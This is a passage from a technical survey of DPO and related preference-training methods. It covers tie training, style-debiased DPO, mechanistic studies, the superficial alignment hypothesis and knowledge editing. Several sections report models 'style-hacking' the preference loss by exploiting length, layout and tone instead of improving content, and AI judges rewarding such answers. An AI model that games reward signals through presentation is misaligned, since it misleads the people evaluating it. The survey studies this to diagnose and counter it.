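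Normalising by length removes the arithmetic advantage of longer answers, but not annotators' preference for them. If the chosen answers are still longer on average, the model can learn to write longer answers. Normalising also doesn't correct for a preference for bullet points, a confident tone or technical vocabulary. Moya and colleagues criticise such measures for treating one symptom at a time.

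### Tie training

Their own remedy, tie training, changes the data and leaves the loss alone. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in spurious features, and a coin toss decides which one to label as chosen. The average difference over many ties is zero, so they teach no preference. They do penalise any preference the model already has. If a tie has margin Δ, the loss averaged over both possible labels is

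$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\big]$$

The loss on a tied pair is lowest when Δ is zero, so training pushes the model towards giving the two answers equal implicit rewards. The features that affect quality are the same in both answers, so training on ties does not act on those features directly.

In the log-linear case with evenly spread features, ties shrink the spurious weights to at most a fraction

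$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0+(1-\alpha)\,\sigma^2}$$

of their former size. Here α is the share of ordinary pairs in the data, and $\lambda_0$ and $\sigma^2$ measure how widely the spurious features vary within ordinary pairs and within ties. If a quarter of the data are ties and their spurious features vary five times as much, at most 37.5% of the weight survives. In the hotel experiment, ties left accuracy at 92% under the original correlations. They raised it from 74% to 83% when the correlations were suppressed and from 64% to 87% when they were reversed.

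Later in 2026, Moya, Matlia and colleagues asked in *Selective Tie Learning* which ties are worth including. A tie between two answers that the model already rates equally has no effect, so they first trained a model on ordinary pairs and then picked the ties to which it gave the largest margins in either direction. The selection step only requires running the model on the candidate ties. On a version of the hotel task with reversed correlations, 500 ties chosen this way brought a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. On another task, where the model had to prefer safe answers despite misleading emojis, accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. The advantage narrows as the selection approaches the full pool of ties. The experimenters could control the spurious features in both tasks, and how to build reliable ties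 from natural data remains an open question.

Specialised fields have an advantage here because, once an expert has verified an answer, a developer can shorten it, reformat it or put it in plainer words, and pair the two versions as a tie. The new version must preserve every fact, and an expert may need to check that it does. According to a discussion under the LessWrong post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, ties can make a model rely less on whatever impresses a hasty judge, but they cannot improve it beyond the judgement of the more careful person who declared the answers equal.

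When an ordinary pair sets an expert's answer against a model's, the two will usually differ in length, tone and layout as well as in content, and DPO will learn all of these differences. Creating the pair by changing a single term in one answer removes the stylistic differences, but the model may then represent the two answers very similarly, which is the risk that the CHES score measures. A developer can compute that score before training and monitor the log-probability of the correct answers during training.

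## Measurements inside trained models: style and content

The theory explains why DPO learns any feature that distinguishes chosen from rejected answers, but it does not show how much of the change in a real model is style. Several research groups have investigated this in preference-trained models, either by comparing internal activations before and after training or by altering activations and observing the effect.

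### Steering features in Gemma 2

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, used sparse autoencoders to make the effects of preference training interpretable. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name, such as flattery or code syntax.

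Ferrao and colleagues froze two of Google's open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it, and trained a small adapter at one layer of each. The adapter strengthens, weakens or ignores each feature at every token. They trained it on UltraFeedback with the loss from SimPO, the length-normalised variant of DPO, which has no reference model and instead uses a target gap between the chosen and rejected answers. Because the adapter can act only through the listed features, its interventions show which of them help to lower the loss.

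Style features concern punctuation, layout, lists and length, while alignment features concern concepts such as honesty, ethics, harm and refusal. The adapter increased style features' share of the active features by about 155% in the 2B model, from 19% to about half, and by about 256% in the 9B model. It reduced alignment features' share by about 44% and 54%, respectively.

An active feature may still have little influence on the loss, so Ferrao and colleagues also cancelled the adapter's changes to one group of features at a time.

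| Adapter changes in effect | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| All | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| All except alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| All except style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| All except both groups | 5.45 | 4.10 |

Per feature, cancelling the style changes raised the loss nearly 37 times as much as cancelling the alignment changes in the 2B model, and nearly 6 times as much in the 9B model. Ferrao and colleagues call this "style-hacking", meaning that the adapter lowers the loss by exploiting presentation instead of improving content.

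This does not compare style with knowledge, because the labelling instructions excluded facts and subject matter from both groups. A feature for the side effects of a drug, for example, would count as neither style nor alignment. With both groups cancelled, the adapter still achieved about a third of its reduction in loss in the 2B model and over half in the 9B model. Some of that remaining reduction could reflect content.

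Some of it could also be style that the labelling missed. A language model sorted the features by reading short, automatically generated descriptions of them, and one researcher checked samples of 300 by hand. In the 9B sample, the language model missed 44 of the 67 features that the researcher considered stylistic. In both trained models, only about half of the features it labelled as alignment-related actually were. If all the wrongly included features had no effect on the loss, the ratios would shrink to 21.7 and 3.1, so style features would still matter more.

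Even an accurate description of a feature can mislead. In the 2B model, the adapter amplified a feature described as legal terminology more than any other in answers about Broadway actors, the names of US states and the music of the 1920s. A developer who saw the same feature rise after training on legal preference pairs could easily mistake the increase for legal knowledge.

The adapter also behaved differently from an ordinary preference-trained model. It often ran words together, and the 9B model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an AI judge compares open-ended answers, fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that style features reached extreme values because SimPO has no KL penalty. DPO has a reference model to restrain it, so it may rely less on style. The mix of features could also differ if the preference pairs came from specialists correcting factual errors instead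 of from general chat.

### Benchmark scores and answer format

Ferrao and colleagues also evaluated models in which SimPO had updated all the weights. They trained the 2B version themselves and used a public 9B version from SimPO's developers. The benchmarks included MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in subjects that include medicine and law, and GSM8K, which has grade-school mathematics problems.

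| Model | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2B, original | 30.1 | 53.5 |
| 2B, after SimPO | 50.3 | 4.4 |
| 9B, original | 33.9 | 75.7 |
| 9B, after SimPO | 58.2 | 77.8 |

After preference training, both models scored much higher on MMLU and the smaller one scored much lower on arithmetic, but these changes may not reflect gains in exam knowledge or a loss of arithmetic ability. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing yields 25%. A 9B model that solves three-quarters of the mathematics problems but hardly beats guessing on MMLU is probably not answering in the form the test requires.

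A second evaluation of the same 9B model supports this explanation. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, reported 72.2% on MMLU and 88.0% on GSM8K, with no drop from the original model. The trained model's MMLU score therefore differs by 14 points between the two test set-ups, and the 24-point gain appears in only one of them. Most of that gain is almost certainly due to format. The same is likely true of the 2B model, although nobody has published a comparable second test of it.

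The 2B model's collapse on GSM8K is harder to interpret. An automatic scorer extracts the final number from each answer, so a change in how the model writes its conclusion can cause correct solutions to be marked wrong. Training could also have damaged the model's reasoning. Ferrao and colleagues do not separate these explanations, which would require reading the answers or scoring them more leniently.

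The adapter experiments show that models with similarly low preference losses can score very differently on mathematics. The final 2B adapter had a loss of 2.58 and scored 7.1% on GSM8K, while an earlier version with a different autoencoder and fewer constraints had a loss of 2.60 and scored 44.1%.

Meng and colleagues tested DPO more directly by training four models on preference pairs for UltraFeedback prompts and comparing each with its starting point. Every MMLU and GSM8K question came with five worked examples, which show the model the expected format. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, had no such examples.

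| Starting model | MMLU, before → after DPO | GSM8K, before → after DPO | TruthfulQA, before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, after SFT | 60.1 → 58.5 | 28.1 → 21.8 | 40.4 → 53.1 |
| Mistral Instruct | 60.4 → 60.5 | 40.5 → 40.3 | 66.8 → 66.7 |
| Llama 3, after SFT | 64.9 → 64.3 | 46.3 → 38.7 | 45.3 → 53.5 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 67.1 → 66.9 | 68.7 → 49.8 | 51.7 → 59.0 |

MMLU scores never changed by more than 1.6 points. DPO on general chat data apparently neither adds nor removes much exam knowledge when the prompt demonstrates the format. This result is weak evidence about DPO on medical or legal pairs, but it makes it even less plausible that the 20-point jump in the Gemma experiments was a gain in knowledge.

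GSM8K scores fell by 6 to 19 points in three of the four models. Meng and colleagues suggest the training data, the hyperparameters or a mismatch between the chat formats used in training and testing as possible causes. They also suggest likelihood displacement, since changing a single token can make a correct calculation wrong. However, *LSC-DPO* (2026), which introduces a newer variant of DPO, reports no drop on GSM8K in Llama-3-8B or Qwen3-8B compared with their SFT versions.

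The gains on TruthfulQA fit Rafailov and colleagues' view that preference training selects from what a model already knows. Meng and colleagues offer a compatible explanation, that the preference data contains pairs that emphasise truthfulness. Such gains would come from better access to stored knowledge.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", while post-training mostly teaches it which formats to use with people. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in the 2023 paper LIMA, after finding that 1,000 examples were enough to turn a pretrained model into a strong assistant.

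In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the superficial part of alignment. They froze every layer of the base Llama 2 models except the output layer, which converts the final hidden embedding into token scores, and trained that layer to imitate the token probabilities of the corresponding chat models. They count whatever this recovers as superficial, because the earlier layers still process the text exactly as before.

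The new output layer recovered all of the chat models' improvement on tests of safety and toxicity. On average, it recovered 78% of the improvement on TruthfulQA but only 58% on GSM8K. In one problem about the total price of several pastries, the base model with the new output layer set out the steps correctly but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model gave the correct total of $694. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning and the integration of context require deeper changes.

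But the 58% is also evidence that style can affect accuracy. The largest differences between base and chat models were in the first few tokens of an answer, where an opening such as "To find" leads into a step-by-step solution. A model that adopts this layout can solve problems it previously got wrong. Chen and colleagues' main experiments did not test DPO, because the Llama 2 chat models were trained with SFT and RLHF.

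Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, object that the hypothesis is based on chat tests, where style matters most. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or multi-step questions. Accuracy $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law, $P\propto D^{1/b}$, where $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling with more data.

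In another experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B on either 1,000 general chat examples from LIMA or 1,000 mathematics examples. The chat-trained model solved 14.7% of the GSM8K problems and the mathematics-trained model solved 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared their answers to those problems, it preferred the chat-trained model's in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics-trained model's in only 0.24%, so a study that relied on such a judge would have chosen the less accurate model.

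Raghavendra and colleagues also found that post-training can make new knowledge more usable. They fine-tuned models on 100 news events from after the pretraining cutoff, then asked questions that combined each event with another fact. A model previously trained in multi-step reasoning answered 55% correctly, compared with 37% for one without that training. These experiments refute a strong version of the hypothesis for post-training in general, but because they all used SFT on correct answers, they do not show that preference pairs would produce the same gains.

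### Measuring how much a model still needs

Part of this dispute comes from the vagueness of words such as "knowledge" and "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\big\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\big\}$$

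This is the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target score when it has access to the model. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, all of which count towards its length. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that are complex on their own need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

The reasoning behind this definition also applies to the distinction between storage and access. The pretrained Olmo3-32B and two smaller models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. A program that small can't contain general mathematical ability, so the ability must already have been in the model.

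This approach is also consistent with Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that more data keeps helping. Raising Olmo3-32B from 72.2% to 78.4% took a program of about 1.2 million bits, about 275 times as long as the one that reached 72.2%. Much larger programs did not improve performance substantially further. Adaptation can therefore require only a short program up to one level of performance and a far longer one beyond it, so whether it looks superficial depends on the level a developer needs.

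Post-training greatly reduces the program size a model needs to approach its best score. The pretrained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score, while the post-trained version's score changed little once the program exceeded about 10,000 bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this to mean that post-training makes existing abilities accessible. However, the post-training data included GSM8K's own training problems, which could explain part of the effect. The comparison also covers all of post-training, so it does not isolate DPO's contribution.

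If a very short program brought a model up to specialist level on a medical exam, most of the required facts must already have been in the model. But failing to find such a program would not prove that the facts were missing, because the minimum program length is uncomputable and a shorter program might exist. The main experiments covered mathematics, translation and instruction following, none of which depends on rare specialist facts the way medicine or law does.

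### Inside models trained with DPO

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared DPO with five other methods, including SimPO, PPO and GRPO. The researchers trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on versions of UltraFeedback. They then tested how easily linear probes, which are simple classifiers, could tell chosen from rejected answers using a model's activations.

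In Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, DPO made chosen and rejected answers harder to separate. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to a rotation of features: most features of the original model survived training, but some changed direction. SimPO left this geometry largely intact. This is another reason to be cautious about applying the Gemma results to DPO, since two losses that produce similar behaviour can change a model's internals differently.

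The probe results did not match the quality of the answers. On MT-Bench, where an AI judge rates answers out of 10, DPO raised Llama's average from 6.33 to 6.45 and Qwen's from 7.35 to 7.39. GRPO made preferences easier to separate, but its scores of 6.36 and 7.35 were also close to the originals. A less readable internal representation is therefore not evidence that a model has lost knowledge.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, study something closer to factual competence, and they intervene in the model instead of only reading its activations. Each question comes with a passage that contradicts what the model has stored, and the desired answer is the one in the passage. They disabled each of the 32 attention layers in Llama-3-8B in turn and measured how much the passage's answer gained or lost against the competing answer. For 283 of 300 questions, at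 least one layer clearly supported the desired answer while another clearly opposed it.

DPO reversed the average effect of 8 layers. Another 11 layers still worked against the desired answer after training, but the share of outputs containing that answer rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. A small set of learned adjustments to the activations, with all the weights frozen, reached 82.5%, so much of the improvement evidently did not require new knowledge in the weights. However, the answer was always in the prompt, so the task measures how readily a model uses a source, not how well it recalls medicine or law.

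The same experiments show how much format can distort a score. After DPO, Qwen2-7B included the passage's answer in 79.3% of its outputs, but only 3.9% of the outputs consisted of that answer alone. A strict exact-match test would have marked nearly all of them wrong.

In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) tried to locate the effect of preference training by copying activations from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B into its base version. Copying had the strongest effect in the middle layers. The evidence is thin, since it covers one pair of models and 80 preference pairs. Chaudhury also describes the tuned model as a product of supervised fine-tuning, so the result cannot be attributed to DPO.

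### From internal changes to competence

Interventions can identify the features a loss depends on and reveal abilities a model already had. Measuring competence also requires testing the model on questions with known answers before and after the intervention. Ferrao and colleagues did this when they retrained their adapters without access to style features. In the 2B model, TruthfulQA rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, even though the preference loss was much worse (3.90 instead of 2.58). In the 9B model, the score rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. At least in the smaller model, the features that most reduced the preference loss were not the ones that made the model most truthful.

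On GSM8K, the same change raised the 9B model from 0% to 18.6% but lowered the 2B model from 7.1% to 2.0%. Ferrao and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each original model relies on features they labelled as style. On the benchmark questions, these features accounted for about half of the total feature activation in the 2B model, but only 16–21% in the 9B model. In a small model, many features labelled as style probably also take part in reasoning, so a large change in these features can also be a change in competence.

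## Controlled experiments on teaching new facts

Testing whether DPO teaches facts requires controlling which facts the model has already seen. To do this, Yamamoto and Kawahara first used continued pretraining to store new material in a model, then applied preference training to questions about that material. Comparing the model before and after preference training shows what that training added or damaged.

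### Storing the facts first

Yamamoto and Kawahara's first benchmark, QuALITY, asks multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. They took 265 of these passages and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 449 million tokens of synthetic text about them. The synthetic text describes, in many wordings, how the people, places and things in each passage relate to one another. It came from EntiGraph, an earlier method for storing a small collection of documents in a model. The model has to answer 4,609 questions without seeing the passages, and guessing would yield 25%. The original model scored 41.24%, and this continued pretraining raised the score to 56.21%.

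For the second stage, GPT-5-mini wrote 26,291 new questions about the same articles, each with a gold answer that gives brief reasoning and a conclusion. Each question had a multiple-choice and a free-text version, which made 52,582 preference pairs. The chosen answer was always the gold one, and the rejected answer was the model's own reply after continued pretraining. This method needs no annotators and appears to target the model's own mistakes.

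The recipe assumes that the model's answers are mistakes, but about two thirds of them were factually correct when GPT-5-mini checked them against the source articles. In the Chrysler Building pair described earlier, for example, both answers give the right option. The share depends on how the answers are judged. When GPT-5-mini was given the two answers without the article, it counted about 89% of the model's multiple-choice answers as correct.

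If the model's answer and the gold answer are both correct, the pair differs only in style. This difference was large in the multiple-choice pairs, where the model's answers averaged 135 words and the gold answers 61. Standard DPO still lowers the probability of the entire rejected answer, including its correct conclusion and supporting details. The chosen answer states the same fact in other words, but the model currently produces the fact through its own wording, so training against that wording can make a stored fact harder to recall.

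### Cancelling the style signal

Yamamoto and Kawahara illustrate their fix, style-debiased DPO, with an example of five preference pairs. Each pair pulls the model one unit towards the style of the gold answers. In two of the pairs, the rejected answer is also factually wrong, so those two also pull the model one unit towards the correct facts.

| Treatment of the three style-only pairs | Total pull on style | Total pull towards the facts |
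|---|---|---|
| Train as usual (standard DPO) | 5 | 2 |
| Discard | 2 | 2 |
| Invert, with weight 2/3 | 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0 | 2 |

The other two pairs also differ in style, so discarding the three style-only pairs is not enough. Inverting those three, with the model's correct answer as the chosen one and the gold answer as the rejected one, pushes the style in the opposite direction. A weight of 2/3 on each inverted pair makes their combined effect on style equal to that of the other two.

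In general, if a share $p$ of the pairs has a factually wrong rejected answer, the weight is $w=p/(1-p)$. The loss for a pair with margin Δ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SD}}=c\,\big[-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big]+(1-c)\,w\,\big[-\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\big]$$

where $c$ is 1 if the rejected answer is wrong and 0 if it is correct. With $N$ pairs, the total style signal is $Np-wN(1-p)=0$. In the example $p$ is 0.4, which gives the weight of 2/3. On QuALITY $p$ was about a third, so the inverted pairs had a weight of about one half.

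The cancellation is exact only at the first training step, and only if the style difference is the same in every pair. Tie training, which labels equally good answers at random, doesn't require the differences to match, but it only reduces the effect of the style signal in the ordinary pairs without removing the signal.

Inversion also creates a new danger, because most pairs now lower the probability of a gold answer. All the gold answers end with the same token, and in preliminary runs the model stopped producing it and repeated itself up to the length limit. Yamamoto and Kawahara therefore excluded that token from the loss. They also added a penalty that applies whenever one of the model's correct answers becomes less likely than under the reference model.

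### Results on QuALITY

The table gives the accuracy of each method's best checkpoint, a saved version of the model from some point during training. KTO uses ratings of individual answers instead of comparisons between pairs. SamPO corrects for length by counting the same number of tokens from both answers, sampling them at random from the longer one.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Change from continued pretraining |
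|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining only | 56.21 | |
| Standard DPO, original settings | 52.77 | −3.44 |
| Standard DPO, pairs with correct rejected answers removed | 56.45 | +0.24 |
| IPO | 55.68 | −0.53 |
| KTO | 56.05 | −0.16 |
| SamPO | 57.32 | +1.11 |
| Style-debiased DPO | 59.17 | +2.96 |

Standard DPO, with the learning rate from the original DPO paper, made the model worse than it was after continued pretraining. A sweep of learning rates showed that much of this harm came from training too far.

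| Learning rate | Standard DPO, best → final (%) | Style-debiased DPO, best → final (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 52.77 → 47.01 | 56.61 → 50.56 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 56.01 → 54.64 | 59.17 → 57.98 |
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 56.53 → 56.27 | 58.01 → 57.22 |

Both methods lost about 6 points late in training at the highest learning rate, and gentler training nearly eliminated the drop. The training settings therefore largely caused the harm from standard DPO, but they don't explain why it failed to help. Yamamoto and Kawahara tried nine combinations of filter and learning rate, and the best reached 56.79%, only 0.58 points above continued pretraining alone.

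The debiased version's advantage is less certain than its headline figure suggests. Over three random seeds, its best checkpoints scored 59.17%, 59.91% and 56.57%, averaging 58.55%. Its final checkpoints averaged 56.83%, and one scored below the continued-pretraining baseline. Picking the best checkpoint by its test score inflates every method's result, and a developer without the test answers could not do it. SamPO's only run scored 57.32% at its final checkpoint, so the data do not establish that style-debiased DPO is better than SamPO's length correction.

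Yamamoto and Kawahara attribute the gain to the inversion because accuracy fell from 59.17% to 55.82% when they removed it. But the two runs used different learning rates. At the same rate of 10⁻⁶, the best score with inversion was 56.61%, only 0.8 points higher than without it. That comparison is imperfect too, since removing the inverted pairs left a third of the data and therefore far fewer training steps.

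### Longer answers as a route to stored facts

Style-debiased DPO still changed the model's style. After continued pretraining, the model's answers averaged 28 words, and many consisted of little more than the chosen letter, although the test prompt asked for reasoning first. Standard DPO reduced the average to 15 words, and SamPO reduced it to two. Style-debiased DPO raised it to 200 words because the model recounted the relevant part of the story before answering.

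One question was why a character called Baxter couldn't use his own bathroom. Before preference training, the model's answer in all eight attempts was that the bathroom was out of order. After style-debiased DPO, it correctly explained that the crew kept the bathroom locked to stop Baxter from leaving the ship, and it chose the correct option all eight times. The debiased model reliably answered 443 questions that both the pretrained model and the standard DPO model got wrong, while the reverse was true of 303. When it was wrong, it typically gave a coherent but false version of the story with equal confidence.

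This looks like better access to stored facts, and it fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that reasoning recovers many facts that models cannot recall directly. But the longer format may explain the result as much as the removal of a harmful signal does. Making the pretrained model reason before answering, without any preference training, would have been a useful control, but Yamamoto and Kawahara do not report one.

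If the gain is real, preference training achieved it with 10.9 million tokens of data, whereas the EntiGraph scaling curve implies that continued pretraining alone would have needed about another 409 million tokens to reach the same 59.17%. This estimate rests on a single point of the curve. Preference training also did little further damage to general abilities. Accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 75.6% to 53.1% during continued pretraining and then to 51.1% during style-debiased DPO.

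### Results on AToKE

The contrast was much sharper on AToKE, a benchmark of facts that change over time. Each of its 8,819 cases has an old and a new fact. For example, the footballer Brian Kidd played for Manchester United from 1967 to 1974 and for Arsenal from 1974 to 1976. The test questions cover both facts, with and without naming the period. Yamamoto and Kawahara again stored the facts through continued pretraining on paraphrases and questions, then trained on 387,287 preference pairs. They repeated the experiment with three models.

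| Model | Rejected answers that were correct | Continued pretraining | Then standard DPO | Then style-debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85% | 0.885 | 0.738 | 0.982 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87% | 0.844 | 0.485 | 0.890 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 27% | 0.684 | 0.673 | 0.916 |

In the Llama model, standard DPO reduced accuracy on the new facts from 0.892 to 0.620, but on the old facts only from 0.878 to 0.855. Across the three models, accuracy fell most in the one with the most correct answers among its rejected responses.

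Standard DPO did not improve Gemma even though nearly three quarters of its rejected answers were wrong, so the problem is not only that some rejected answers were correct. The gold answers averaged three words and Gemma's own answers 14, and the rejected answer was longer in every pair. Even pairs whose rejected answer was wrong therefore carried a strong style signal.

These results come from a single seed, and the grading was lenient towards long answers, since GPT-5-mini accepted any answer that contained the expected fact and did not contradict it. About 18% of the debiased Llama model's answers ran to more than 1,000 words, mostly the same one or two sentences repeated, and GPT-5-mini accepted 98.8% of these. The median answer was only 10 words long, so repetition does not explain the whole gain, but a user would reject many of the accepted answers.

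The experiment also doesn't fully separate access from storage. The gold answers in the preference pairs contain the tested facts, so preference training exposed the model to them again. Yamamoto and Kawahara argue that the gain must come from access, because standard DPO used the same gold answers and did not produce it. SFT on those gold answers would have been a more direct control, since it would show how much of the gain comes from further exposure alone.

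### Is the fault in the loss or in the pairs?

The repair keeps DPO's logistic loss and mainly changes which answer is preferred and how much weight each pair gets. On AToKE, with the same starting model and gold answers, the score was 0.738 with the original labels and 0.982 with the new ones. IPO and KTO changed the loss but kept the labels, and neither helped on QuALITY. Most of the problem therefore comes from pairs in which a correct answer is labelled as rejected.

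The loss is still partly responsible, since SamPO's gain came from changing only how the loss sums over tokens. The full repair also weights examples by the judge's confidence, penalizes lost knowledge and excludes the ending token, and Yamamoto and Kawahara did not isolate the effect of each change.

Two other groups improved factual accuracy by correcting the pairs or by masking parts of them. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) addresses pairs in which the rejected answer is more factual than the chosen one. For example, an annotator might prefer a confident statement that Sydney is the capital of Australia to the correct answer, "Canberra". On general preference data, standard DPO raised the rate of answers with noticeable factual errors in five of seven models, including from 18.2% to 23.8% in Qwen2-7B. The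 paper's method swapped the labels of pairs in which the rejected answer was more factual, and required a larger margin where only the chosen answer was factual. It produced a lower error rate than standard DPO in all seven models. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, which may have inflated the improvement.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, found the same problem within single answers. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write several answers to each question, and an automatic checker labelled every sentence as correct or incorrect. They used the answer with the largest share of correct sentences as the chosen answer and the one with the smallest share as the rejected answer. Most rejected answers still contain some true sentences, and standard DPO makes those sentences less likely. Mask-DPO excludes them from the loss, along with the false sentences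 in chosen answers.

On topics absent from training, standard DPO raised the share of correct sentences from 49.2% to 68.4%. The number of correct sentences fell slightly, from 461 to 447, while the number of incorrect ones fell from 476 to 206. The model had learned to leave out false statements, which is valuable in medicine or law but does not mean it knew more. Masking raised the share of correct sentences to 77.5% and their number to 548. However, a second checker found almost no change in correct facts per answer, with 5.95 before training and 5.90 after.

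Gu and colleagues argue that masking changed the model's knowledge. When they sampled many answers to each question and kept the most factual one, the trained model still outscored the original. If training had only changed how likely the model was to give each answer, the original should have caught up. But the gap shrank from 23 points with one sample to 13 with 256. The score is also the share of sentences that are factual, so a model that omits doubtful claims scores well at any number of samples.

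In their experiment most relevant to domain training, the model wrote the chosen answers with a source document in its prompt and the rejected answers without one. Training on these pairs reduced the share of correct sentences to 39.4%, about 10 points below the original model. The trained model wrote more correct sentences than before (877) but also far more incorrect ones (1,347). Gu and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between the two prompts. Plausibly, the model learned to write answers as detailed as those based on a document without learning the facts in it. Gold answers from specialists could have the same effect if they contain much that the model does not know.

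Better factual labels do not remove stylistic differences either. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that more factual answers tend to be shorter because they omit false statements, and that DPO therefore teaches the model to give much shorter answers. To prevent this, the paper used only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 10%.

### Knowledge editing

When the rejected answer is wrong or outdated, DPO-style training can change a model's factual answers. *Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization* (Rozner, Battash and colleagues, 2024) applied it to knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a model without retraining it. The chosen answer is the new fact, and the rejected answer is the model's current answer. The model answers again after every eight training steps, and training on that fact stops once its answer matches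 the new fact, which took 29 steps on average.

KDPO, their variant of DPO, also changes how the model produces the rejected answer. Suppose the model says that Lionel Messi was born in "Rosario, Argentina", and an edit should change this to "Milan, Italy". Standard DPO lowers the probability of "Argentina" after "Rosario", which may damage the correct association between the two. In KDPO, the model instead predicts each token of the rejected answer from the new answer so far. After "Milan", it is likely to predict "Italy", which is also the next token of the chosen answer, so the two gradient terms cancel and training doesn't change that association. Both terms now act in the same context at every position, which, by the earlier analysis of the softmax function, also removes the squeezing effect.

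Rozner and colleagues made 500 successive edits to each of four models. On a set of counterfactual edits, standard DPO succeeded 66–81% of the time and KDPO 65–93%. The methods differed more in locality, the share of unrelated answers that stay unchanged. In Llama-2-7B, locality was 28.0% after standard DPO and 47.9% after KDPO.

The method closest to SFT is FT-M, which fine-tunes one layer on the new answer alone. In Llama-2-7B, FT-M's success rate across four datasets was slightly higher than KDPO's (93.5% against 92.2%), but its locality was much lower (27.3% against 45.4%). KDPO did better on both measures in the other three models. In Llama-2-7B, then, the rejected answer helped to protect other facts but not to insert the new one.

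Some of the edits are fictitious, which makes them a good test of whether training stores new facts. One names a "Gabrielle Bordaberry" as the father of the Uruguayan politician Juan María Bordaberry, and the model gave that answer after standard DPO. This is hard to explain as better access to something the model already knew. However, the training applied a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ to a single layer, a hundred times the rate in the original DPO settings. The argument that DPO preserves what the model has stored assumes that the model stays close to its reference, and these experiments give little reason to expect that it did.

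Success rates for edits can also overstate what a model has learned. Many evaluations use teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct answer up to each token and has it predict only the next one. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) found that AlphaEdit, an editing method without preference training, scored 0.912 this way but only 0.604 when the model had to write the whole answer itself. Sample outputs such as "us Blue Jackbers" suggest that Rozner and colleagues also used teacher forcing, in which case their success rates are probably too high.

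Preference training has a different role in Jung and colleagues' own method. An ordinary likelihood loss inserts the new facts, while preference pairs on unrelated prompts help preserve the model's general behaviour. The preference loss resembles DPO's but has no reference model. Without the preference loss, the model still produced the edited facts almost as often (0.826 instead of 0.830), but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about them fell from 0.633 to 0.014. Guessing among four options would give 0.25, so the model was probably either no longer answering in the required form or choosing the outdated fact. In either case, preference training helped the model use the new facts but had almost no effect on inserting them.

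### PASTA

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *PASTA*, had earlier combined continued pretraining, SFT and standard DPO, and got much better results than standard DPO did on QuALITY. They used 128 Japanese news articles on culture and entertainment from May to July 2024, after the training cutoff of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each article, GPT-4.1-mini wrote 200 paraphrases for continued pretraining and 50 question-answer pairs for SFT and DPO. As in the later study, DPO used the gold answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. Each further round of training repeats all three stages.

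The original model answered 2% of questions about the articles correctly. In the table, the scores after each stage are for questions from the training data, and the last column is for new questions about the same articles.

| Questions per article, round | After continued pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, first round | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 50, second round | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
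| 500, first round | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 500, second round | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

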